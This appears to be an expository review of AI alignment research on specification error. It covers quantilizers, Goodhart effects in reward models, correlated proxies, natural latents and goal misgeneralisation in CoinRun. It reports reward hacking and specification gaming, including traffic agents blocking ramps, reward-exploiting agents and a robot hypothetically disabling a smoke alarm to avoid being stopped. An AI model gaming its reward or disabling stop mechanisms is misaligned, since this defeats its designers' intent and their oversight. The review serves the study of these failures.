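The theorem is about attributes that the goal leaves out completely. Giving an attribute slightly the wrong weight can reduce true utility far less. If the website's goal included diversity and well-being at 90% of their proper weight, the system would settle at about 5.26 each for revenue and engagement and 4.73 each for diversity and well-being. True utility would be 19.97 out of a possible 20. So designers who can list everything that matters, even with rough weights, may be in a much better position than designers who can measure only half of it perfectly.

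Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the system keeps every omitted attribute exactly as it was, any gain in its score is a real gain. But diversity and well-being already take up 98 of the website's 100 units of resources, so the system couldn't improve anything. It would also need to identify the omitted attributes to leave them alone, which is another problem of reference.

The person could instead revise the goal as the world changes, each time naming the attributes where a little more would be worth most. On the website, those are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, when she should stop. This guarantees an improvement only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often she checks, doesn't interfere with her revisions, and doesn't waste resources. If it might give up diversity for almost nothing, the best outcome she can guarantee comes from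 switching it off immediately.

Combining the two remedies reaches the best possible state, assuming diminishing returns. At each step, the goal includes only the attribute where a small increase is worth most and the one where it is worth least, and the robot holds everything else fixed. The website would trade diversity for revenue until both were 5, then do the same with well-being and engagement. The person has to know what matters most at every step, which is hard when one attribute is the well-being of a community.

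### Choosing from the top tenth

Designers can also limit how hard the system searches. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents the *quantilizer*, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, for example weighted by how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

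A q-quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times the base distribution's. Suppose one in 10,000 of the plans a person might choose would flood the house. A 0.1-quantilizer has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing such a plan, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a 1 in 100 chance. These limits hold even if a faulty utility function ranks the flood above everything else.

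In the million-plans example, picking at random from the 1,100 accepted plans is quantilizing with q = 0.0011, if all million plans are equally likely to begin with. The chosen plan still fails 91% of the time. But if only ten of the million plans are disasters, the chance of picking one is at most 10/1,100, or about 0.9%. Quantilizing therefore makes sense when ordinary failures do little harm and disasters are rare among the things a person might do.

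Quantilizing makes a system considerably less useful. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the top tenth of human attempts, as the utility function ranks them, so it can do only about as well as those attempts. If only one plan in 10,000 succeeds, q has to be about 1/10,000 before the top fraction can consist mostly of successes, and the expected cost can then be up to 10,000 times that of the human attempts. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers also behave poorly over repeated choices. After ten separate choices with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can be ten billion times as likely as it was for the person.

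The direction of the proxy's errors matters too. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true performance into an explicit reward and a hidden remainder, and assumes that human demonstrations lose at most a known amount from the remainder on average. If the proxy can greatly overrate an action but can't greatly underrate one, a quantilizer gives the best guarantee. If it can underrate but can't greatly overrate, either imitating people or maximising the proxy gives the best guarantee. If the errors can be large in both directions, only imitation gives any guarantee.

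*When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, suggests that the last case is the realistic one for a fully general autonomous system, because its actions could have complicated effects far into the future. A comment under the post uses teachers' pay to show where a limit on optimisation might work. If a bonus rises with every extra point on pupils' tests, all teachers have a reason to teach to the test. But if teachers get the full bonus for passing a threshold, good teachers who care somewhat about real learning can pass it by teaching normally.

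Carey also tested quantilizers on three computer games with deliberately faulty rewards. In all three, the agent that maximised the reward exploited the fault, and quantilizers did better than it at the intended task. Compared with plain imitation, a 0.01-quantilizer did clearly better at making a simulated leg hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games. One of these was a pinball game, the only one for which the theory gave a useful guarantee.

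### Large errors and badly placed ones

Developers who train language models on human feedback limit optimisation in a similar way. They train the model to score highly on a learned reward, but penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc also used to compare world models.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail when the reward's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the chance that a response's reward is too high by more than t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one response in a billion. Raising that rate to one in 100 adds at least 10 to the average reward and produces a divergence of about 0.22 bits. If the model instead uses errors above a million, it needs them in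 only one response in 100,000 for the same gain, and the divergence is about 0.0004 bits. A policy can therefore receive an enormous reward while almost always responding as the original model did and being no more useful.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, things go well. Average quality then rises without limit as developers relax the penalty, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. Independence matters a great deal here, as an example from Kwa and colleagues shows. True quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Responses with a quality between −1 and 1 have errors with a variance of 4, and all other responses have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But a response can score 10 only if its quality is ten standard deviations above the mean, or if it is an ordinary response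 with an error of at least 9, which is 4.5 standard deviations. The second is vastly more common, so selecting for very high scores yields ordinary responses with huge errors. (Kwa and colleagues give the average quality in the limit as 0. It should be 1, because the best of the ordinary responses need slightly smaller errors, but either way more selection stops helping.)

Kwa and colleagues examined two publicly available reward models and found rewards that looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain why small reward models still make a language model worse when it optimises them too hard. They suspect instead that error and quality depend on each other. Developers can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but this is a drawback where real results are heavy-tailed, because a share-trading agent, for example, would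 have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from how designers choose proxies. A traffic manager might use average speed because, with ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. Ordinary driving is the *base policy* in this example, meaning the behaviour under which the correlation holds. But when the researchers trained simulated self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the motorway's entry ramps. Traffic on the motorway flowed freely, while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

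They call a proxy *r-correlated* if it has a correlation of r with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. For such a proxy they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where both gains are relative to the base policy and in standard deviations. The term χ² measures how far the new policy's situations and actions have moved from the base policy's. It is 0 if nothing has changed, and 9 if the new policy's situations and actions are on average ten times as common as they were before.

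Suppose r is 0.9 and the proxy has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least (1 − 0.44)/0.9, or about 0.63 standard deviations. If χ² is 9, the lower bound is −0.34, so the true reward may have fallen. The same gain in the proxy can therefore be safe or unsafe, depending on how far the system's behavior shifted to achieve it.

The table gives median true rewards from their experiments, where higher is better. They tried different penalties for moving away from the base policy, and the fourth column shows the best result.

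| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with best penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |

The penalty prevented the disasters, but in the pandemic task it gave up most of the possible improvement. In the insulin task, giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the actions but eventually takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalising changes in the situations a policy reaches rather than in its actions. Their best results depend on choosing the right strength of penalty, which is harder without being able to measure the true reward.

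### Newer results on capable systems

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal determines whether over-optimising the proxy is useless (a *weak* Goodhart's law) or harmful (a *strong* one). *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the pattern: as the discrepancy's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's, the correlation between proxy and goal at high scores falls towards zero and then becomes negative. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to errors that aren't independent of the goal.

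Small errors can also lead to very poor performance when they reward a means to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for an agent that maximises its average reward over time. Suppose the household robot earns 100 points for bringing Maria a cup and then has no clean cup for 1,000 steps, so it averages about 0.1 points per step. If its designers also give it 1 point per step for holding a clean cup, because it must hold one to deliver it, the robot earns about ten times as much by holding the cup forever. The extra point is only 1% of the reward for a delivery, but the robot can collect it at every step.

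*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which almost any fixed goal about outcomes leads to catastrophe once an agent is capable enough. In the paper's model, most possible outcomes are worth close to nothing to people, and the present world is worth much more. A robot controlled by a random, untrained network does little harm because it just falls over. A superintelligent robot with a random goal would rearrange the world to satisfy that goal, and would very probably produce one of the nearly worthless outcomes. To be safe, a goal has to contain enough information about what people value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that this would take an impractically large number of bits. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results.

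This is probably the strongest theoretical case against tolerating errors in a very capable system. It is less clear how far a real system falls short of the information it needs. Everything designers tell it counts, and a model trained on a large part of the internet has received a great deal of information, though much of that has little to do with what people value. A designer would also need some way to find the right limit on capability before going past it.

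### Designs that ask for less precision

Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a specification is good enough. The checker was equally accurate for the adviser's ten plans and for the million, and Laidlaw and colleagues' bound changed sign while the correlation stayed at 0.9. The differences came from how hard the system searched, or how far it moved from familiar behaviour. The location of the errors also matters, because a search can pass over a thousand errors on low-scoring plans and still find the one on a high-scoring plan. Designers may do better to control where errors fall than to try to remove them all.

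One way to tolerate more error is to make the system cautious in unfamiliar situations. Rudner and Toner describe *inverse reward design*, in which a system treats its stated goal as one piece of evidence about what people want. A robot whose designers tested its goal only in kitchens would act cautiously in a laboratory, where the same goal might mean something they never considered. Conservative concepts, which limit the system to outcomes that resemble known examples, have a similar effect. Both approaches rule out some of the new methods that make a capable system worth having.

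Designers can also accept errors in one direction only. Suppose a robot must never move quickly near a person, and it treats anything warm, moving or roughly human-sized as a person. It will slow down for dogs and for coats on hooks. If it meets 1,000 objects a day, ten of them people, and wrongly counts 5% of the rest as people, it will slow down unnecessarily about 50 times a day. This is annoying, but designers don't have to define "person" exactly, and they can check that a broad category leaves nobody out more easily than they can check that a narrow one is correct.

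Counting some non-people as people is safe only in a prohibition. A robot told to serve tea to as many people as possible could serve 50 coats and dogs instead. The category also fails when people's interests conflict, since a robot choosing whom to carry out of a fire might take a mannequin first. Even in a prohibition, the category must include every person in every plan the robot could consider. If the rule slows the robot down, a search for faster plans will tend to find any people the category misses, such as someone lying still under a cold blanket.

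A coarse description of an event works in much the same way. Designers could avoid defining an emergency by having the robot stop whenever a smoke alarm sounds, glass breaks, somebody shouts or the robot loses contact with its operator. If false alarms occur on one day in 20, and the robot stops for the rest of the day each time, the household loses up to 5% of the robot's work. This is an acceptable loss if the robot has no stake in whether it stops. A robot that scores points for finished work does have a stake, and could take the battery out of the smoke alarm to keep working.

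## Theorems on when two models share a concept

Broad categories and automatic stops make an imprecise pointer less dangerous, but it would be much better if the machine already had the concept its designers meant. The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, developed by Wentworth, gives some reason to hope for this. According to LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, it holds that most systems affect distant things only through a small summary of their details, that people's everyday concepts are such summaries, and that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones. If this is right, designers could look for the machine's version of a person's concept and attach a goal to it.

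Soares, who shares this hope, illustrates it with a box of gas. Someone who knew the state of every molecule almost perfectly, and could simulate them all, could predict the speed of one molecule after a long time. Anyone who knows less can only give a probability for each speed, and these probabilities depend on the average energy of the gas. A superintelligence with less precise measurements can predict the speed no better than a physics student can, so both need something like the concept of energy. The hope is that both would also need something like the concepts "cup" and "tree".

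Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, note that children learn new words from a handful of examples. Five yes-or-no examples can separate at most 2⁵ = 32 possible meanings, so a child who learns "cup" from five must have ruled out nearly all other meanings beforehand. This is good evidence that people share concepts, but weaker evidence about machines, because they have different senses and learn from different data. Wentworth and Lorell therefore look for conditions that guarantee a shared concept.

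### Two photographs of a cup

Suppose Maria's mother and the robot both study pairs of close-up photographs, one of a cup's handle and one of its base. Each cup is red or blue with equal probability, and both photographs show the colour. Each photograph also shows one of eight equally likely scratch patterns, and the scratches on the handle are independent of those on the base. The mother and the robot agree on the probability of every possible pair of photographs, but they may explain the pairs with different latent variables.

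Wentworth and Lorell ask when the mother can be sure that her variable Λ is a function of the robot's variable, whatever variable the robot uses. Their answer involves two conditions, in which X₁ and X₂ are the photographs:

- *Mediation*: anyone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one photograph by seeing the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: either photograph is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

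A *natural latent* is a variable that meets both conditions. In this example, colour is one.

| Possible variable | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Yes | Yes |
| Colour and handle scratches | Yes | No, because the base doesn't show the handle's scratches |
| Handle scratches only | No, because the photographs still share a colour | No |
| A constant | No, for the same reason | Yes, trivially |

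### The translation theorem

The theorem assumes that the two agents divide the data into the same parts, give those parts the same probabilities, and each have a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Under these assumptions, the mother can guarantee that her variable is a function of the robot's if and only if hers is a natural latent.

To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose the robot's variable didn't determine the colour. Then red and blue would both be possible for some value of that variable, perhaps with a 50% chance each. The photographs are independent given the robot's variable, so there would be a 25% chance of a red handle with a blue base. But no such cup exists, so the robot's variable must determine the colour.

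The mother's variable must satisfy redundancy because the robot is free to use either whole photograph as its latent variable. The handle photograph satisfies mediation, because someone who already has it learns nothing more about it from the base photograph, and the same holds with the two photographs swapped. For the mother's variable to be a function of whatever the robot uses, it must therefore be a function of each photograph separately, which is redundancy. "Colour and handle scratches" fails because a robot that uses the base photograph has no record of the handle's scratches.

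If both agents have natural latents, each agent's latent is a function of the other's, so the two carry the same information even if the agents encode it differently.

Real data rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. Let M be the robot's variable. Let ε_m be the information in bits that X₁ and X₂ still share once M is known, and let ε_r be the largest uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing either part alone. Then

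H(Λ | M) ≤ ε_m + 2ε_r

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, but it also follows from a short calculation:

1. The uncertainty about Λ given M splits into two terms: H(Λ | M) = I(Λ; X₁ | M) + H(Λ | M, X₁).
2. The last term is at most ε_r, because X₁ alone nearly determines Λ.
3. X₂ alone also nearly determines Λ, so Λ can share at most ε_r more information with X₁ than X₂ does.
4. Given M, X₂ shares at most ε_m with X₁. Adding the three errors gives the bound.

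### A coin flipped 2,000 times

Suppose a coin has an unknown probability b of landing heads, and someone flips it 2,000 times. Let X₁ be the first 1,000 flips and X₂ the rest. The halves are independent given b, so b satisfies mediation exactly. It satisfies redundancy approximately, because the share of heads in either half estimates b with a standard error of √(b(1 − b)/1,000), or about 0.016 for a nearly fair coin. Halves with 612 and 598 heads, for example, give estimates of 0.612 and 0.598.

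Splitting the flips into halves matters because a single flip gives very little information about b. If each flip counted as a separate part of the data, redundancy would fail badly.

Even 1,000 flips can't determine b exactly. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, b rounded to the nearest 0.1 has an entropy of about 3.4 bits, and either half of the flips leaves about 0.33 bits of uncertainty about the rounded value. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is near a rounding boundary, such as 0.55. By the theorem, any variable that makes the halves independent leaves at most about 0.65 bits of uncertainty about the rounded bias. Coarser rounding would reduce this error but weaken mediation, because if we know only that a coin's bias is between 0.55 and 0.65, a high count in one half still makes a high count in the other more likely.

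Wentworth and Lorell work out a simpler case, the median of the first 1,000 flips, which just records whether heads or tails came up more often. Knowing the second 1,000 flips leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this median, so by the theorem, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits. The actual figure is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose, but it still guarantees that anyone who knows the bias can nearly always say which side came up more often.

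### Where the guarantee runs out

Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the two parts of the data obey some exact constraint, such as having the same colour, and are otherwise unrelated. Suppose the handle and base match in only 90% of cups. If the mother uses the handle's colour as her variable, the base leaves 0.47 of the original one bit of uncertainty about it. If she uses a constant, the photographs still share 0.53 bits of information. Either way, the theorem guarantees very little. If 99% of cups match, the uncertainty about the handle's colour falls to 0.08 bits, and the guarantee becomes useful.

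Redundancy also excludes anything the chosen data don't determine. If X₁ and X₂ are two frames from the camera in the diamond vault, the diamond's presence isn't a natural latent over them, because a tampered camera can produce the same frames after a theft. Designers could instead take X₁ and X₂ to be the atoms in two halves of the stone, since the mathematics doesn't require anyone to observe the variables. But the theorem would then require the person and the machine to assign the same probabilities to arrangements of atoms, and most people have no opinion about those probabilities.

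Wentworth and Lorell present their theorem as a response to Quine's indeterminacy, and it rules out many strange translations. It uses conditions that people can check, whereas Lewis relied on nature to make some meanings more eligible than others. But the theorem does not distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, because latent variables for the two would carry the same information. People must still discover which words go with which natural latents, over which parts of the world.

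Agreement on predictions is a demanding assumption, because people want help from machines that predict better than they do. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample to a theorem Wentworth and Lorell would have liked, that agents with similar predictions have similar natural latents. In the counterexample, two agents predict the input and output of a cable that carries a million random bits. One is almost sure that the output copies the input, and the other is almost sure that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰.

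For the agent that expects a copy, the whole message is a natural latent, with an error of about a billionth of a bit. For the doubtful agent, an empty variable is a natural latent with a similarly small error. Their latents therefore differ by a million bits, although the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits. If the cable does make copies, checking 100 of the million bits would convince the doubtful agent.

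Several readers doubted that this was a fault, because a short scientific paper can rightly change how researchers divide up the brain, and the two agents do hold very different views of the cable. The post suggests a partial repair in which each agent builds its latent by resampling each end of the cable from its own beliefs about that end given the other. The latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the cable. A general bound for this construction gets worse as the number of variables grows.

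*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* proves a more favourable result. If a latent is robustly natural over a mixture of distributions, it is also natural over the distributions in the mixture. The theorem came from asking what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car.

These theorems are not about motivation. A robot may have a variable that determines the colour of every cup and still choose cups by weight.

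### Objections to the earlier theory

The best-known critiques date from March 2023, before the translation theorem. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner wrote out proofs of several of Wentworth's earlier results and listed what was missing. One of their objections also applies to the translation theorem, which establishes that one variable determines another but not how hard the second is to compute from the first. A well-encrypted photograph of a cup determines the cup's colour, but nobody without the key can read the colour from it. Wentworth agreed and said that his main work over the previous month had been on the representation of abstractions.

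They also objected that the definitions depend on how we divide up the world. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. If we describe them by their two positions, either position reveals the side, so the side is redundant information. If we describe them by their midpoint and the gap between them, only the midpoint reveals the side, so it is no longer redundant. Wentworth replied that physics favours variables that belong to one place, so nobody should mix the states of distant regions. One critic answered that physicists use centres of mass all the time. The 2025 theorem doesn't settle this dispute, because it assumes that the agents have already agreed on how to divide up the world.

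After questioning Wentworth about the mathematics, Soares found that one of the central results applied only to an infinite number of variables, and he couldn't get a useful finite version from it. He objected that the result therefore didn't apply to windows, because there are only finitely many of them. Chan, Lang and Jenner made a similar complaint. Wentworth agreed and told them the finite case had turned out to be harder than he expected. The 2025 theorem addresses this objection, since it needs only two variables and gives its errors in bits.

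Another of Soares's objections is still largely unanswered. Wentworth had used the theorem that, roughly, if a short summary captures all the information a large data set contains about some hidden quantity, the probabilities must have a certain simple form. Soares replied that the existence of short summaries was what needed explaining. Wentworth accepted this as "a great big gap in the current theorems". The translation theorem has a similar gap, because it applies only if a natural latent exists, and it doesn't establish that there is one for "window".

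Soares expects that any definition loose enough to include windows will allow a great many natural abstractions, and that a mind's structure, training and goals will determine which ones it uses. If he is right, finding a natural latent for "cup" would not show that a particular machine relies on it. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuition, though not a theorem, for why it might. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system that can pass only limited information between its parts would benefit from using it.

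Chan, Lang and Jenner also worried about the lack of major experiments, since Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim. Wentworth answered that he had run some simple checks on small networks, and that he was trying to reach the right answers quickly, not to produce a defensible proof. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on the theory.

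### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, which he published in 2025, starts from the problem of storing data so that people who ask about only part of it need to look up as little as possible to get an answer. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, contrasts it with Claude Shannon's information theory, which studies how to encode data when you have to encode all of it.

To score a model, Eisenstat labels each latent variable with the parts of the data it helps to produce. For any group of parts, he adds up the bits in all the variables that contribute to it and compares the total with the fewest bits that could describe the group. In the cup example, colour takes one bit and each scratch pattern takes three.

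| How the model stores the photographs | Bits needed for the handle | Bits needed for the base | Bits needed for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, handle scratches and base scratches as separate variables | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| The handle photograph, then whatever is new in the base photograph | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| One compressed file | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| *Fewest possible* | *4* | *4* | *7* |

All three models compress the full data equally well, but only the model with separate variables gets a perfect score for every group. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski compares this to the difference between squeezing information together and sorting it into droplets.

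Condensation can also describe layers of concepts that a single natural latent can't. Suppose there are two photographs of each of two cups. All four photographs show the same glaze, but each cup has its own colour. The glaze alone doesn't satisfy mediation, because two photographs of the same cup also share its colour. The glaze and both colours together don't satisfy redundancy, because no photograph shows both cups. Condensation stores the glaze for all four photographs, a colour for each pair, and, for each photograph, the scratches that only it shows.

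Eisenstat proves that if two models both have perfect scores, then for any group of photographs, the variables that contribute to every photograph in the group, taken together, carry the same information in both models. For the two photographs of one cup, these variables are its colour and the glaze. When the scores are only nearly perfect, some of the information may end up in neighbouring variables, and the guarantee is looser. The claim, as *Elementary condensation* summarises it, is roughly that there is a right answer to what the concepts in some data are.

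The two theories have different starting points but are closely related. Anyone with a natural latent can turn it into a condensation with at most about twice the error, and the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's. Condensation therefore has some of the same limits. A perfect score requires each photograph on its own to reveal every variable that contributes to it, and the theorem counts bits regardless of how hard they are to compute. *Research directions in condensation* lists finding interesting models that meet the theorem's conditions as future work.

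### Balls, dogs and monogamy

*A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, complains that Wentworth and Lorell keep returning to a few examples, such as gases, dogs, trees, teacups and biased coins. They rarely discuss friendship, loyalty or goodness, although the wider debate about alignment is often about ideas like these. The post proposes a set of concepts on which to try each new piece of the theory, much as programmers run the same tests on each version of their software:

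- balls in general, and a particular ball called Bluey
- oranges
- a closed volume of gas
- dogs in general, and a particular dog called Fido
- monogamy
- consciousness

The list leaves out verbs, adjectives and relations between concepts, and the post doesn't yet work through the mathematics for any entry. It still identifies a real weakness. A gas has the same temperature throughout, so any part of it reveals the temperature. It's much less clear which two parts of the world would each reveal whether a couple is monogamous.

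Readers suggested some harder cases. Chairs are alike in that one person can sit on them, which depends on human bodies and habits. Honesty may only make sense between agents that communicate as near equals, since few people would call an ant trap dishonest. If a superintelligence regarded people as people regard ants, it might have no use for the concept when dealing with people. Another commenter, responding to the 2023 critique, raised the number three. If there are three objects on a bedroom floor, examining any one of them doesn't show that there are three.

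A follow-up in July, *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, describes natural latents as hard to find because the conditions are so strict, but very good when they exist. It also points out that a latent variable belongs to an environment. Language models have mostly observed text that people wrote, so they might not form the same latents as someone who handles cups every day. If they do, this may be because people had already put their own concepts into the text, and the agreement would then be weaker evidence that any capable learner finds the same latents.

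### What a learner needs in order to recover latent variables

One reader of the 2023 critique thought the theory should draw more on learning theory, because minds can only share concepts they can learn. Researchers in *causal representation learning* study the closely related question of *identifiability*, which is whether a learner's data can determine the latent variables that produced it.

Often they can't. Suppose photographs of a cup depend on its sideways position z₁ and its distance from the camera z₂, and that these are independent and follow the same normal distribution. Now define two diagonal coordinates:

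u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The variables u₁ and u₂ are also independent and follow the same normal distribution. A model that uses them can generate the same photographs, with the same probabilities, as a model that uses position and distance, so no number of photographs will favour one model over the other.

Moving the cup can distinguish the two sets of coordinates. If someone pushes it one unit sideways, z₁ changes by 1 and z₂ stays the same, while u₁ and u₂ both change by about 0.71. A learner that knows the push changed only one underlying variable can therefore reject the diagonal coordinates. According to *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, interventions on every latent variable are enough to recover them under weak assumptions. A model with 10,000 latent variables would need at least 10,000 such interventions. Other results rely on several views of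 the same scene, extra information about each observation, or restrictions on how latent variables produce the data.

These results require particular kinds of data, which the translation theorem does not. But they answer a question the theorem leaves out, since it starts with two agents that have already learned their models. A household robot could easily collect some of the data by pushing cups around all day and filming them from several sides. It would be much harder to change Maria's happiness without directly changing anything else, and the designers would need some way to know whether they had succeeded.

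## Experiments on whether networks learn the intended concept and act on it

The theorems give conditions under which two learners must share a concept, but nobody designs neural networks to meet those conditions. Researchers can instead look inside trained networks to see whether they contain the concepts people mean. They can also test a network where the intended concept and a similar one lead to different behaviour, and see which concept it follows.

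### Whether separately trained networks agree

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its *representation* of that input. Two networks may use completely different numbers for the same photograph, so researchers compare how each network relates many inputs to one another. For example, two networks' representations partly agree if both place a photograph of Maria's cup close to photographs of other cups and far from photographs of dogs.

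In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that capable networks are converging on a single statistical model of reality, whatever data they learn from. They measured agreement between two networks by finding each item's nearest neighbours in both and calculating the fraction of neighbours shared. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another. The researchers then gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and language models the captions. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, even though they had learned only from text.

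The agreement was still low, at only 0.16 out of 1. If each list has ten neighbours, that is an average of 1.6 in common. Chance would give about 0.01 for 1,024 captioned pictures, so the agreement was well above chance, but most of the networks' neighbours differed. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or real disagreement. Some of it probably came from missing information, since more detailed captions raised the score. Some ideas, such as "I believe in the freedom of speech", are also hard to show in a picture.

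Larger networks can also appear to agree more just because they are larger. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. First, some measures that compare the overall arrangement of all the items give high scores to wide representations, which use many numbers per item, even if they are unrelated. For example, two networks that produce only independent random numbers for 1,000 pictures score about 0.09 on a common measure, centred kernel alignment, if they use 100 numbers per picture, and about 0.5 if they use 1,000. Second, researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, and deeper networks have more layers to compare, so they are more likely to get a high score by chance.

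To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only agreement above a level that shuffled data rarely reached. The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its centred kernel alignment with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. When agreement was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable networks therefore agreed more about which items are neighbours, but there was little evidence that they agreed more about the distances between items or the overall arrangement.

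Researchers still disagree about how to interpret this. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026) objects that such comparisons change two things at once, because the local measures depend on relations between items while the global ones depend on exact geometry. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues rank the possible kinds of agreement from weak to strong. They point out that the original hypothesis claims one of the strongest kinds, while its evidence is of shared neighbours, one of the weakest.

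Shared neighbours would not be enough to give the household robot its goal, because two networks might both place a photograph of Maria next to one of her twin sister without either representing the difference between them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also argues that the evidence fits a much weaker claim, that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. As with natural latents, some of the agreement may come from the people who took the photographs and wrote the captions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied convergence in models that predict the results of actions, which are the kind a robot would plan with.

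### Reading a concept and changing it

Designers also need to find a concept inside a particular network and use it. They can look for it with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from the network's internal numbers. They can also use a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites those numbers as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers can then *steer* the network by turning a feature up or down.

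Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested such tools on several concepts at once, including sentiment, subject area, voice and tense. Most features responded to only one concept, though each concept involved many features. But steering a single feature often changed several concepts, even under idealised conditions. A feature that responds only to cups might therefore seem to identify cups perfectly, yet steering it could also change how a robot treats bowls.

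This is a problem for any plan to find the right concept and attach a goal to it, because researchers usually check a feature by seeing what it responds to. The problem doesn't show that networks lack ordinary concepts, but *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, a January 2026 talk, raises that broader doubt by suggesting that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. If so, a model that uses "cup" correctly in a thousand ordinary sentences could still fail on a case that no person would find difficult.

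### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known test of whether behaviour follows the intended concept uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and rewarded them only for reaching it. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

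They called this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The reward was correct in every training level, but it never distinguished getting the coin from going right.

Counting coins overstates how well agents pursue them, because an agent running to the right will hit many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could be because the standard agent was better at staying alive. When the standard agent missed the coin, it kept running to the right.

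Langosco and colleagues also examined what each of the agent's two parts had learned: the *actor*, which chose moves, and the *critic*, which estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then made the wall at the end passable. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. So the actor had learned to go right, the critic had learned to assign high value to reaching the wall, and neither had learned about the coin.

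Agents became much better at going for the coin when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random position, and more variation helped further. In a separate replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could find them anywhere. The amount of variation needed depends on the task. In a maze game where the goal was to reach some cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner. The agent still used the corner as a guide unless that region was quite large.

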